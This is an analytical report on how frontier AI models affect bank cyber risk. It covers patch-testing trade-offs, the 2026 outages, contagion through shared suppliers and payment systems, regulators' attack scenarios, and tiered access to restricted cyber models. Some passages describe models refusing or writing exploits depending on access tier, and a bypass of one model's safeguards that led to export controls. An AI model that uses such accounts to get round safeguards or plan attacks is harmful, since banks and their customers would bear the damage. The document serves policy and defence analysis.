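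A better remedy may be to patch first the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. Of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. If a bank could tell in advance which flaws attackers would use, most of its backlog could safely wait. Some organisations are fairly good at this and patch likely targets before CISA lists them. Abbasi reports that they did so for 63.7 million instances in 2025, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. The 1.4% also reflects only past attacks, and attackers may start using flaws they once ignored if exploits are cheap to produce.

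### Speed against testing

The ESRB expects banks to face trade-offs among several imperfect options:

- patch quickly, and put the stability of their systems at risk;
- assess and test first, and leave systems open to known flaws in the meantime;
- fix the most dangerous flaws first, knowing that attackers may chain together the ones that remain;
- adopt a different approach altogether, and risk not fixing severe flaws fast enough.

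The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a British industry group, leans towards faster repairs. Its June 2026 guidance draws together comments from industry and public authorities, according to FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). A&O Shearman's summary, *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), reports that repair times may need to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. This is not a deadline, and CMORG also tells firms to weigh rapid patching against its effect on their services. Still, repairs within days would be much faster than Verizon's median of 43 days.

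A simple formula shows why the best amount of testing falls when attackers get faster, and why the bank is worse off even if it adapts perfectly. Suppose a bank has a new patch and tests it for T days before installing it. The expected cost is

C(T) = h·T·L + p(T)·D

Here h is the chance per day that an attacker exploits the flaw, L is the loss from a breach, p(T) is the chance that the patch is still faulty after T days of testing, and D is the loss from an outage. Each day of testing increases the first part and reduces the second. In an invented example, L is $100 million, D is $20 million and p(T) = 0.1/(1+T), so an untested patch has a 10% chance of causing an outage and one day of testing halves that chance. The cost is lowest when one more day of testing adds as much to the expected loss from a breach as it removes from the expected loss from an outage, which gives T = √(0.1·D/(h·L))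 − 1.

| Daily chance of exploitation | Days of testing | Chance of a faulty patch | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.3 (best) | 1.6% | $0.58m |
| 0.5% | 5.3 (old habit) | 1.6% | $2.98m |
| 0.5% | 1 (best) | 5% | $1.50m |
| 2% | 0 (best) | 10% | $2.00m |

When exploitation becomes ten times as likely, the bank should cut its testing from about five days to one. If it keeps testing for five days, its costs are twice what they would be with one. But even with one day of testing, its costs are about two and a half times what they were before, and the chance that a patch causes an outage triples. If the number of patches also doubles, from 3.5 a week to 7, the expected number of faulty patches rises about sixfold, from roughly 3 a year to 18. The 18 is not a forecast, but the example shows that a bank can make the right decision every time and still have many more outages.

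The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice.

- **The queue.** T counts only the days of testing. In the backlog example a flaw waits 21 weeks before anyone starts on it. Even at the lower daily chance of 0.05%, that wait would add about $7.3 million in expected breach losses, far more than any choice about testing could save.
- **Changes in the danger.** The daily chance of exploitation isn't constant. It can jump when the maker releases a patch, and again when somebody publishes an exploit.
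- **Installation in stages.** A bank can install a patch on a few machines first and watch them. A faulty patch then does much less damage.
- **Other protection.** In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter on this subject, which Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* quotes. Where patching would disrupt essential services, they recommend compensating controls, meaning other measures that reduce the risk while the flaw remains. In the gateway case, staff could approve by hand every order with two amounts until the large employer had changed its payroll files.
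- **Harm to others.** D covers only the bank's own loss, although an outage at one bank can delay payments at others.

Installing fixes in stages and adding other protection both make the choice less stark, and a well-run bank would use them before it gave up testing. But neither reduces the number of flaws, and someone also has to design and check each measure.

### Outages in 2024 and 2026

The best-known bad update predates the models. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its protective software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update changed how the software detected attacks and did not patch a vulnerability. Customers could not test it first because updates of this kind installed automatically. The ESRB cites estimates that the incident cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue,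 more than $5 billion. The incident shows how large D can become when thousands of organisations receive the same faulty update at once.

Many organisations had to patch in a hurry after 21 October 2026, when the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The news leaked early, so website owners had a shorter quiet period than usual. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that some of them, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, a compensating control that disrupts service.

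Five days later, the only successful attacks that SC Media UK reported were against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose. Quick patching by so many organisations may have prevented mass attacks in October, but no one can test whether slower patching would have been enough. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the patching led to some limited outages and delays.

A cluster of larger outages followed in November. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that they were connected or that criminals had caused them. The organisations gave different explanations:

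| Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, about 13 November | Email and other workplace services failed worldwide | In part, a failure during a server upgrade; a "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft had begun to deploy in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | US flights could not take off for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
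| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Delayed transactions, including at other banks | A software bug in a hardware system of its own |
| Apple, 17 November | App Store, Apple Music and support services went down | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | An internal network for classified information went offline | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to "come back up" after patching that followed the PHP alert, and that this had happened at the NSA. His account is the clearest link on record between a flaw that AI helped to find and a major outage. The outage he described resulted from the patching and involved no attacker.

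Microsoft's case is less clear. The company said that AI and agents had not caused its outage but did not specify what the network fix was for, so the fix may have had nothing to do with security. The defect went unnoticed from the summer until November, so a few more days of testing would probably not have found it. This points to another weakness of the formula, which assumes that testing steadily removes the danger. Some faults appear only under conditions that nobody thought to test.

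JPMorgan Chase attributed its outage to "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and ruled out a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026). Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* reports that customers could still reach their accounts and money, and that transactions were back to normal by Monday evening. Even so, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that banking regulators contacted lenders to make sure they had contained the problem and that no attack had caused it.

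A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that badly implemented patches had played a part in the "banking outages" as well as the NSA's. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches played a part in the outages. JPMorgan's public explanation doesn't mention a patch, but it is compatible with these accounts because a patch can introduce a bug. The link between patches and outages is plausible for the banks, but the evidence is much stronger for the NSA.

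Urgent patches continued to arrive the same week. Calif, a security start-up, said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a security update, and on 18 November, two days after JPMorgan's outage, US cyber authorities urged organisations to install it.

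## How an attack could spread through the financial system

Financial authorities worry more about an attack that stops many institutions at once, or stops one that all the others need, than about a theft from a single bank, which mainly harms that bank and its customers. Banks owe each other money every day, run much of the same software and rely on the same few payment systems, so an attack can disrupt banks that were not attacked themselves.

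Individual banks have too little reason to guard against this. A bank that improves its security pays the full cost, but part of the benefit goes to other banks, which can count on its payments arriving. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) see this as a reason for governments to intervene. Their paper is an IMF Note, which carries its authors' views and not necessarily the IMF's. They worry more about the scale of attacks than about new kinds of attack, because attackers with AI could find the same flaw at many institutions and use it at almost the same time.

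### Shared software and cloud suppliers

Many banks run their own copies of the same program, like the payment gateway in the earlier example. An attacker who finds a flaw in it still has to break into each bank separately, but the same exploit may work on all of them. Banks also rent computing and storage from the same few cloud companies. If one goes down, every bank that depends on it loses the service at the same time.

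An attack that disables a supplier can then disrupt the firms that rely on it. The ESRB notes that the damage depends on the supplier's market share. A supplier may also shut down its service as a precaution, which the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists among the ways trouble at one provider could reach many firms. The report also names smaller shared suppliers, companies that manage other firms' computers, and telecoms networks as possible channels. In a bad case, a supplier might not have enough staff to help all its clients recover at the same time.

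A bank can limit the damage by dividing its network into zones, so that an intruder who gets in through one supplier's software can't reach everything else. It can also keep a second supplier ready, but that only helps if the second supplier doesn't use the same faulty component, which is hard for a bank to check. Authorities can't easily check this for the whole system either, because the EU's supplier registers have gaps and some institutions don't have to keep a register.

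An invented example shows how much a shared supplier changes the risk. Twenty banks each have a 1% chance of being down on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that exactly k of them are down together is

P(k) = C(20,k) · 0.01^k · 0.99^(20−k)

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of twenty. Adding up the chances for k = 5 to 20 gives about 0.00000137, or one day in 730,000. Now suppose that all twenty depend on one supplier that fails on 1% of days, and that nothing else ever goes wrong.

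| Cause of failure | Average number of banks down | Days with at least one bank down | Days with five or more down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank fails independently, on 1% of days | 0.2 | 18 in 100 | 1 in 730,000 |
| A shared supplier fails on 1% of days | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 (all twenty) |
| A shared supplier fails on 0.1% of days | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (all twenty) |

The average number of banks down is the same in the first two rows, because each bank is down on one day in 100 in both. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference. But five or more independent banks would be down together about once in 2,000 years, while the shared supplier would take down all twenty banks three or four times a year.

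The last row is closer to the choice real banks face, since a large cloud company may well be more reliable than a bank's own machines. Moving to the better supplier makes sense for each bank because it cuts that bank's outages by nine tenths. But a day with five or more banks down, though still rare, is about 730 times as likely as it was when the banks failed independently.

### Payment, clearing and settlement systems

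Some shared systems belong to the financial sector itself. A payment system moves money between banks. A clearing house works out what the two sides of a trade owe and often guarantees the trade. A settlement system carries out the final exchange of the money and the securities.

If one of these systems stops, its members can't make payments or deliver securities through it, however good their own security is. Companies may then miss wage payments, and an investor who has bought bonds can't pass them on to the next buyer. The ESRB considers these systems particularly vulnerable because they are hard to replace. Banks can't quickly move a country's large payments to a different system.

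Adrian and colleagues cite two outages as evidence that such trouble can reach core markets. One affected TARGET, the payment and settlement services of the euro area's central banks, in February 2025, and the other affected the Bank of England's system for large sterling payments in 2023. Neither was a cyberattack, and the operators got both systems running again. The outages are good evidence of how much depends on these systems, but weaker evidence of what an attack would do, because an intruder may still be inside when the system restarts.

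Operators can switch to a second site, keep the system open late or handle the most urgent payments by hand. A second site protects well against a fire or a power cut, but less well against a software flaw if it runs the same software. In a formal warning in July 2026, the ESRB said protecting these systems was essential and told operators to review their security thoroughly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

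### Banks that run short of cash

A bank makes many of its payments with money that arrives the same day. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $3 billion today, B owes C $3 billion, and C owes A $3 billion. Each has $1 billion in its account at the central bank. On a normal day that is enough, because the banks can pass the same money around several times.

Then an attack stops A from sending payments but not from receiving them. B can pay C only the $1 billion it already has. C adds its own $1 billion and pays A $2 billion. All $3 billion is now in A's account, where nobody can use it. B still owes C $2 billion and C still owes A $1 billion, though neither was attacked or lost any money.

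The central bank can break this chain by lending B $2 billion against good collateral, meaning assets that the central bank can keep if B doesn't repay. B then pays C in full, C pays A, and B repays the loan once A recovers. C could also protect itself by withholding its payment to A as soon as it learns that A can't send. But if banks withhold payments from every bank they have doubts about, they spread the shortage themselves.

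Banks also keep reserves of cash for such days, and a large enough reserve at B would have prevented the problem. An attack on the settlement system would be harder to deal with, because B might be unable to hand over its collateral, or the central bank might be unable to pay out the loan. The same attack would then cause the shortage and block the usual remedy.

### Depositors and investors who lose confidence

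People may also withdraw money from a bank that is working normally. After an attack on one bank, depositors and investors can't easily tell which others have the same weakness, and the banks may not know either. Banks that look similar to the one attacked, especially smaller ones, suffer next, as depositors move money to banks that seem safer and investors demand higher interest to lend. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so even a false rumour can leave a bank short of cash.

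It is often sensible for an individual depositor to move their money, though the ESRB describes some of these reactions as irrational. Moving it takes little effort, and waiting could mean losing access to it for days, so depositors are hard to reassure. Deposit insurance covers their money if the bank fails, but it doesn't help someone who has to pay rent this afternoon while the bank's systems are down.

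Quick, credible information about which banks are affected would help most in a panic, along with central bank loans and a fast return to normal service. Attackers can make it harder to provide that information. Adrian and colleagues point out that AI can produce convincing fake recordings and false market stories in large numbers, so a panic might begin without any break-in. EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) described attackers as anonymous and hard to trace. If officials don't know who attacked or how, they can't promise that the attack is over.

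### Many small attacks, or one large one

The ESRB calls the risk "systematic" when attackers hit many institutions independently, and "systemic" when the harm is great enough to impair the financial system as a whole. One attack on a payment system could cause systemic harm directly. Many unrelated attacks could also cause it if they come faster than the system can absorb them.

The example of the twenty banks also illustrates the second route. Suppose cheap AI tools increase the share of days each bank is down from 1% to 5%, and the failures remain independent. Five or more banks would then be down together on about one day in 390, or roughly once every 13 months instead of once in 2,000 years. This requires no coordination and no shared supplier. Such overlaps increase much faster than the attacks themselves, so a steady rise in ordinary crime could become a problem for the whole system.

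The ESRB illustrates the dangers with three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity. It offers them for discussion and assigns them no probability.

**Loss of trust in smaller institutions.** In separate attacks, criminal groups use frontier models to steal money or demand ransoms from small and medium-sized banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Most of the banks lose little, and the authorities have to intervene in only one failing bank, but several crypto companies go bankrupt. Customers of smaller banks move their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which raises their borrowing costs and causes more money to leave.

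In a long-term espionage scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models for themselves. Within three months, their intelligence services have gained hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. Some banks notice anomalies but generally dismiss them as noise, and payments continue as usual. Over the years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to win contracts and negotiations, and EU banks lose market share.

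In one scenario of coordinated disruption of infrastructure, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and uses it to get into payment, clearing and settlement systems. Intelligence agencies know that the state has the model but expect it to attack defence, energy and water companies. When the state fears discovery, it brings its attack forward, spreads false information to cause panic, and leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. The backup arrangements are inadequate, and the EU financial sector suffers severe short- and long-term damage.

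The third scenario is severe partly because it rests on many assumptions. In it, the intelligence is wrong, the EU has no comparable models and no common system for sharing signs of an attack, and the backups fail. The backup failure is assumed and doesn't come from a test. The scenario still shows which defences would have to fail together for the system to stop.

Some of the assumptions have also become outdated since the ESRB finished collecting data on 1 June. The third scenario, espionage, assumes that a few states keep the strongest models to themselves, but open-weight models have since roughly matched Mythos Preview. A state would now need a newer model to have the secret advantage this scenario describes. The first scenario fits current events best, since the attacks that Britain's NCSC has reported used cheap tools.

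### What the authorities measured

The authorities base their warnings on several kinds of data, most of which concern attackers or software rather than links between banks.

Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike figures showing that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that intruders needed an average of only 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the same network. The great majority of the attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software, because the intruders moved through authorised routes and trusted systems. Faster patching would do little against an intruder who logs in as an employee, so a bank also needs tight control over which systems each user can reach.

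The Bank of England collected companies' own figures on the software flaws they had found and fixed. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. These figures support the view that banks will have to patch more, but they don't show how an outage would spread.

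The Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) covers 57 financial firms. In the survey for the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents named a cyberattack among their five main risks to the British financial system, and 26% called cyber risk the biggest. The firms answered between 19 January and 16 February, before the alarm about Mythos. The survey measures opinion, and the same firms remained confident in the system's stability.

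The ECB comes closest to counting attacks over time. In *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Guido Pistorius and Jonas Wendelborn used records of cyberattacks retrieved on 10 November, together with test results for AI models. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports several limits that the authors themselves acknowledge:

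- The records cover publicly reported attacks that have a political side or involve critical infrastructure, and they leave out many ransomware attacks by ordinary criminals.
- The people who keep the records widened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the rise since then.
- Reports arrive late, so recent figures are incomplete.

The article's test results are firmer. Chinese models matched Mythos on the simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its release, but only the most advanced models could handle the harder ones. These results agree with AISI's estimates of the lag and suggest that attackers will get better tools, but they don't directly show whether banks would fail at the same time.

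### What the authorities judge

In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern" that the models raise (FSB, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he warned that AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence in markets everywhere, especially because a few suppliers serve so many firms. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that Bailey also said many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

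Bailey's letter also covers dangers unrelated to hacking, such as high share prices and heavy borrowing by investors. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports his warning that one large shock, or several together, could set off a number of these weaknesses at once. A moderate cyberattack might therefore do more harm when investors are already nervous. This is plausible, but the FSB's summary of the letter does not estimate how likely it is.

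The Bank of England's report is more specific. Its Financial Policy Committee considered three scenarios of its own, which it calls indicative:

- In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. Banks still have to patch constantly and come to depend on a few AI companies.
- In the middle case, large firms protect themselves well, but smaller firms and some suppliers don't, and a failure at a shared supplier disrupts several institutions at once.
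- In the worst case, the backlog of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply. Attackers hit several firms and suppliers together, and the disruption reaches payments, trading, clearing and settlement.

The committee expects more patching, and therefore more errors, in all three cases. Its best case also assumes that models don't quickly get better at attacking. They probably already have, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardest simulated network. The middle case assumes that models still can't reliably attack well-defended targets on their own and at scale. AISI's tests don't disprove this, because nobody was defending the network, so the middle case seems to describe late 2026 best.

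According to the ECB's analysis, AI could favour attackers, at least in the near term. Attackers can use cheap agents freely, while banks pay more for the best models and have to follow rules that slow their decisions. The analysis predicts, much as the other bodies do, that trouble would spread through interrupted operations, financial links and lost confidence. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said the same week that the models' cyber abilities and the dependence on a few technology suppliers carried systemic risks, according to trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026).

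This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Bailey chairs the FSB, is governor of the Bank of England and sits on the committee behind the Bank's report. The ECB's president also chairs the ESRB. Several of the bodies rely on the same AISI tests, and the Bank of England cites IMF work to support its point about shared suppliers. The four bodies should be taken seriously because they have good access to confidential information from banks, but their published work contains no measurement of how far an AI-assisted attack on one bank would spread to others.

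### Why past attacks stayed local

Most cyber incidents in finance have each harmed only one institution, as the ESRB says. The financial system has also coped with wider disruption. Neither CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 nor JPMorgan's outage in November 2026 started a run on banks. The known AI-assisted attacks in Mexico and South Korea haven't caused a financial crisis either.

European banks are in good financial health too. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says they have weathered past shocks well and are strongly placed to absorb more, with ample cash, spare capital and solid profits. In an attack, a bank with plenty of cash could keep making payments for longer when others don't pay it, and a profitable one could bear the cost of repairs. But neither cash nor capital can restart a clearing house or restore a bank's ability to send payments.

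The ESRB replies that the past was calm because attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped, large coordinated attacks were expensive, and attackers rarely aimed at the financial system as a whole. If frontier models change these conditions, the past is a poor guide to the future.

AISI's simulated attacks strongly support the reply's point about cost, because almost any criminal group could afford them. The rise that the NCSC has seen since September also makes it reasonable to expect more overlapping attacks, but the NCSC's account covers several sectors and doesn't show how often banks were attacked at the same time.

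Cheaper attack tools don't make people want to destroy the payment system. Criminals need it to collect ransoms and move stolen money, and most states would suffer from a financial crisis themselves. The ESRB attributes the aim of causing general disruption only to hostile states and those who work with them. This limits the number of likely attackers, but a criminal could still cause wide disruption by accident, for example by freezing a small software company's systems for ransom without knowing that forty banks depend on it.

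Regulators also cannot assume that banks' defences are good enough to compensate. The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Some of the deficiencies could be minor, but nearly three quarters of the lenders received poor scores.

Regulators are right that the lack of a systemic attack so far doesn't prove the system safe, but they haven't shown that one is likely. The ESRB expects the models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, which would make the next few years the most dangerous. Its board members will reassess the risk every quarter. Better evidence could come from exercises in which several banks and a shared supplier fail together. The Bank of England runs system-wide cyber stress tests and expects them to focus more on such joint failures.

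## Which banks get access, and how findings are shared

If many banks use the same faulty program, the best outcome is that one of them finds the flaw early and the others hear of it before attackers do. Whether this happens depends on which banks are allowed to use the strongest models and what they do with their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access, releasing a model, or its full cyber abilities, only to organisations they have approved.

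### What the companies unlock, and for whom

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank, and the other ten are technology companies or open-source organisations. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it set aside up to $100 million in free usage. Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws and run simulated attacks on their own systems. Anthropic expected them to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", so each member could decide how much to share.

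OpenAI admits more people but gives them different levels of access. Its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and checks who applicants are and what they do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differ, using a published flaw in React, a common set of tools for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit, but the same model with Trusted Access wrote one. The Trusted Access version refused a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. Approved users still can't get help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network or attacking other people's systems.

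In August OpenAI reorganised this into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, Trusted Access is now the approval system inside Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security programme. OpenAI has two layers of protection, filters that screen requests before they reach the model and the model's own training to refuse. Blue removes the filters but keeps the ordinary model, while Red gives access to a model trained to refuse less.

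OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many of a set of advanced requests its models completed, such as chaining exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95%. These figures don't measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence, but they do explain a common complaint from defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had met high refusal rates across the frontier models.

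Anthropic moved to a similar system on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which includes the Mythos models:

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
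| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on critical systems, such as interbank transfer infrastructure | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Most banks belong in the first tier, because running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. Members of Project Glasswing move to the top tier automatically.

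### Banks and market infrastructures with access

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the total at about 200. Crisanto and colleagues give the total as about 150 in their text, but their timeline describes those 150 as new.

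Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the Financial Times, list the New York Stock Exchange and Swift among the organisations with access. Swift, which is based in Belgium, runs the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Both fit Anthropic's stated aim of admitting organisations whose failure would harm very many people. When Swift finds and fixes a flaw in its own systems, it also protects thousands of banks that have no access.

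JPMorgan Chase had Anthropic's Mythos Preview from the start, and Goldman Sachs said in April that it had the model too. Outside the United States, OpenAI gave more banks access than Anthropic did. FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks* reports that nine British banks received GPT-5.5-Cyber, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, and that NatWest and Santander already had access. Japan's three largest banks, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui, were also to get it, according to FStech's *OpenAI gives Japanese banks access to most powerful cyber model*. Rolfe's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity AI Access to Major UK Banks* adds selected, unnamed financial institutions in Canada and the rest of Europe.

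### The dispute over access, April to July 2026

The ESRB says access went first mainly to institutions in the United States, then to some in a few other countries, none of them in the EU. British and Japanese banks were also waiting for access. On the day Anthropic announced its expansion, Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered them its own model instead.

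The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. It didn't reach every EU member state, and none of the newly added organisations that Crisanto and colleagues name is a euro area bank.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, and to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, after someone found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could let users search for software flaws, the US government issued an export control directive covering both versions.

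Accounts differ on what Anthropic did next. Crisanto and colleagues write that it cut off foreign users, while the ESRB writes that it suspended access for all customers to be sure it complied. The US Commerce Secretary then allowed about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, government agencies and infrastructure providers, to use Mythos 5. This fits the ESRB's account better, since US organisations would hardly have needed permission if only foreign users had lost access.

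The government lifted the controls on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass, but this did not add anyone to Project Glasswing. On 7 July, FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans* still described euro area banks as excluded from Mythos. The ESRB's note, also from July, treats the controls as still in force, so its account of European access quickly went out of date.

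### What banks can get in late 2026

Since October, a bank in Frankfurt, Manila or rural Kansas can apply for Defense Access the same way as a large New York bank. Applicants need a paid account, proof of identity, a description of their security work and a few basic controls, such as logins that require more than a password. The rules do not list permitted countries.

Anthropic's rules leave it a lot of discretion. According to the early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that somebody could divert the model to other uses or compel the applicant to hand over access. A bank in a country whose government can give it secret orders might fail on the last point, however good its security. Anthropic also says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United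 States and abroad. Neither company's rules list the members, so it is hard to tell how many European, Asian or small US banks have been accepted.

Banks that don't get direct access, or don't want it, have other routes:

- **Scanning tools.** Since 21 August, customers with a Claude Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. The bank receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access.
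- **Security suppliers.** OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their products. A security firm with Anthropic's approval can also run Claude for a bank and hand over a finished report.
- **Public models.** These can review code and find flaws in it, but they block much of the work of proving that a flaw is exploitable.

The first two routes are probably the most useful for a small US bank. Red Team Access requires a named team of testers and evidence of an established security programme, which many small banks lack. Defense Access is easier to get, but the bank still needs someone who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

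Users in a company's programme don't always get access to everything its latest model can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model to defensive tasks such as code review, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It promised Daybreak users more advanced functions later.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause does not affect banks that already use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Banks that rely on Anthropic's public models will have to keep using Fable 5.2 for now, while attackers' tools continue to improve. If Anthropic gives its next model to approved organisations first, as it did with Mythos Preview, only approved banks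 will again have the company's best tool. Banks that can qualify for Defense Access therefore have good reason to apply before they need it.

### Is the head start worth the exclusion?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

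JPMorgan Chase had almost seven months with a Mythos model before anyone could download an equivalent, while a bank that gained access under the October rules had about four weeks. The later bank gets a newer model, Mythos 5.2, which gives it a new lead, but it has had much less time for the slow work of dealing with the flaws in its old systems.

Excluded banks also benefited to some extent. Glasswing members searched operating systems, browsers and open-source components that nearly every bank uses, and a flaw found by one member leads to a patch for everyone. Members could not search an excluded bank's own programs, but attackers can't easily get copies of those either, so shared software was a sensible place to start. The excluded banks' main disadvantage may be that they learn of a flaw only when the patch is released, at the same time as attackers who study the patch.

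The ESRB, however, warns that governments could restrict access no matter how well the companies choose. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, whose governments can decide who buys from them. The ESRB thinks a government could use access to put pressure on the EU, and that frontier models might permanently come under export controls like those once placed on encryption. Lasting exclusion could also make European banks look less secure, so that investors charge them more to borrow and customers move to banks elsewhere.

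The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises Australia's banks, calls this sovereign access risk. Crisanto and colleagues describe it as the possibility that a foreign regulator's decision about an AI company could impair a bank's critical processes. The risk applies to banks with access as well as those without. A bank that has built its code review around a model can lose access overnight, even if the model is not faulty and nobody has attacked the AI company. Therese McCarthy Hockey of APRA discussed the risk in a speech on 24 June, twelve days after the US directive showed how it could happen.

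The interruption lasted only 19 days, and public models from other companies remained available. A bank with a second model ready could have continued most of its work. But every replacement of similar quality also came from the United States or China, so a second supplier protects a European or Australian bank better against a company's decision to cut off access than against a government's.

This arrangement has also given private companies more power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Banks compete with each other, and Anthropic has no public mandate to choose between them. Still, the alternatives in April were to release Mythos Preview to everyone, including attackers, or to no one. The case for restricting access temporarily was strong, and Anthropic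 treated the restriction as temporary, writing in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such abilities. That case weakens with each month that capable defenders lack access while equivalent models spread.

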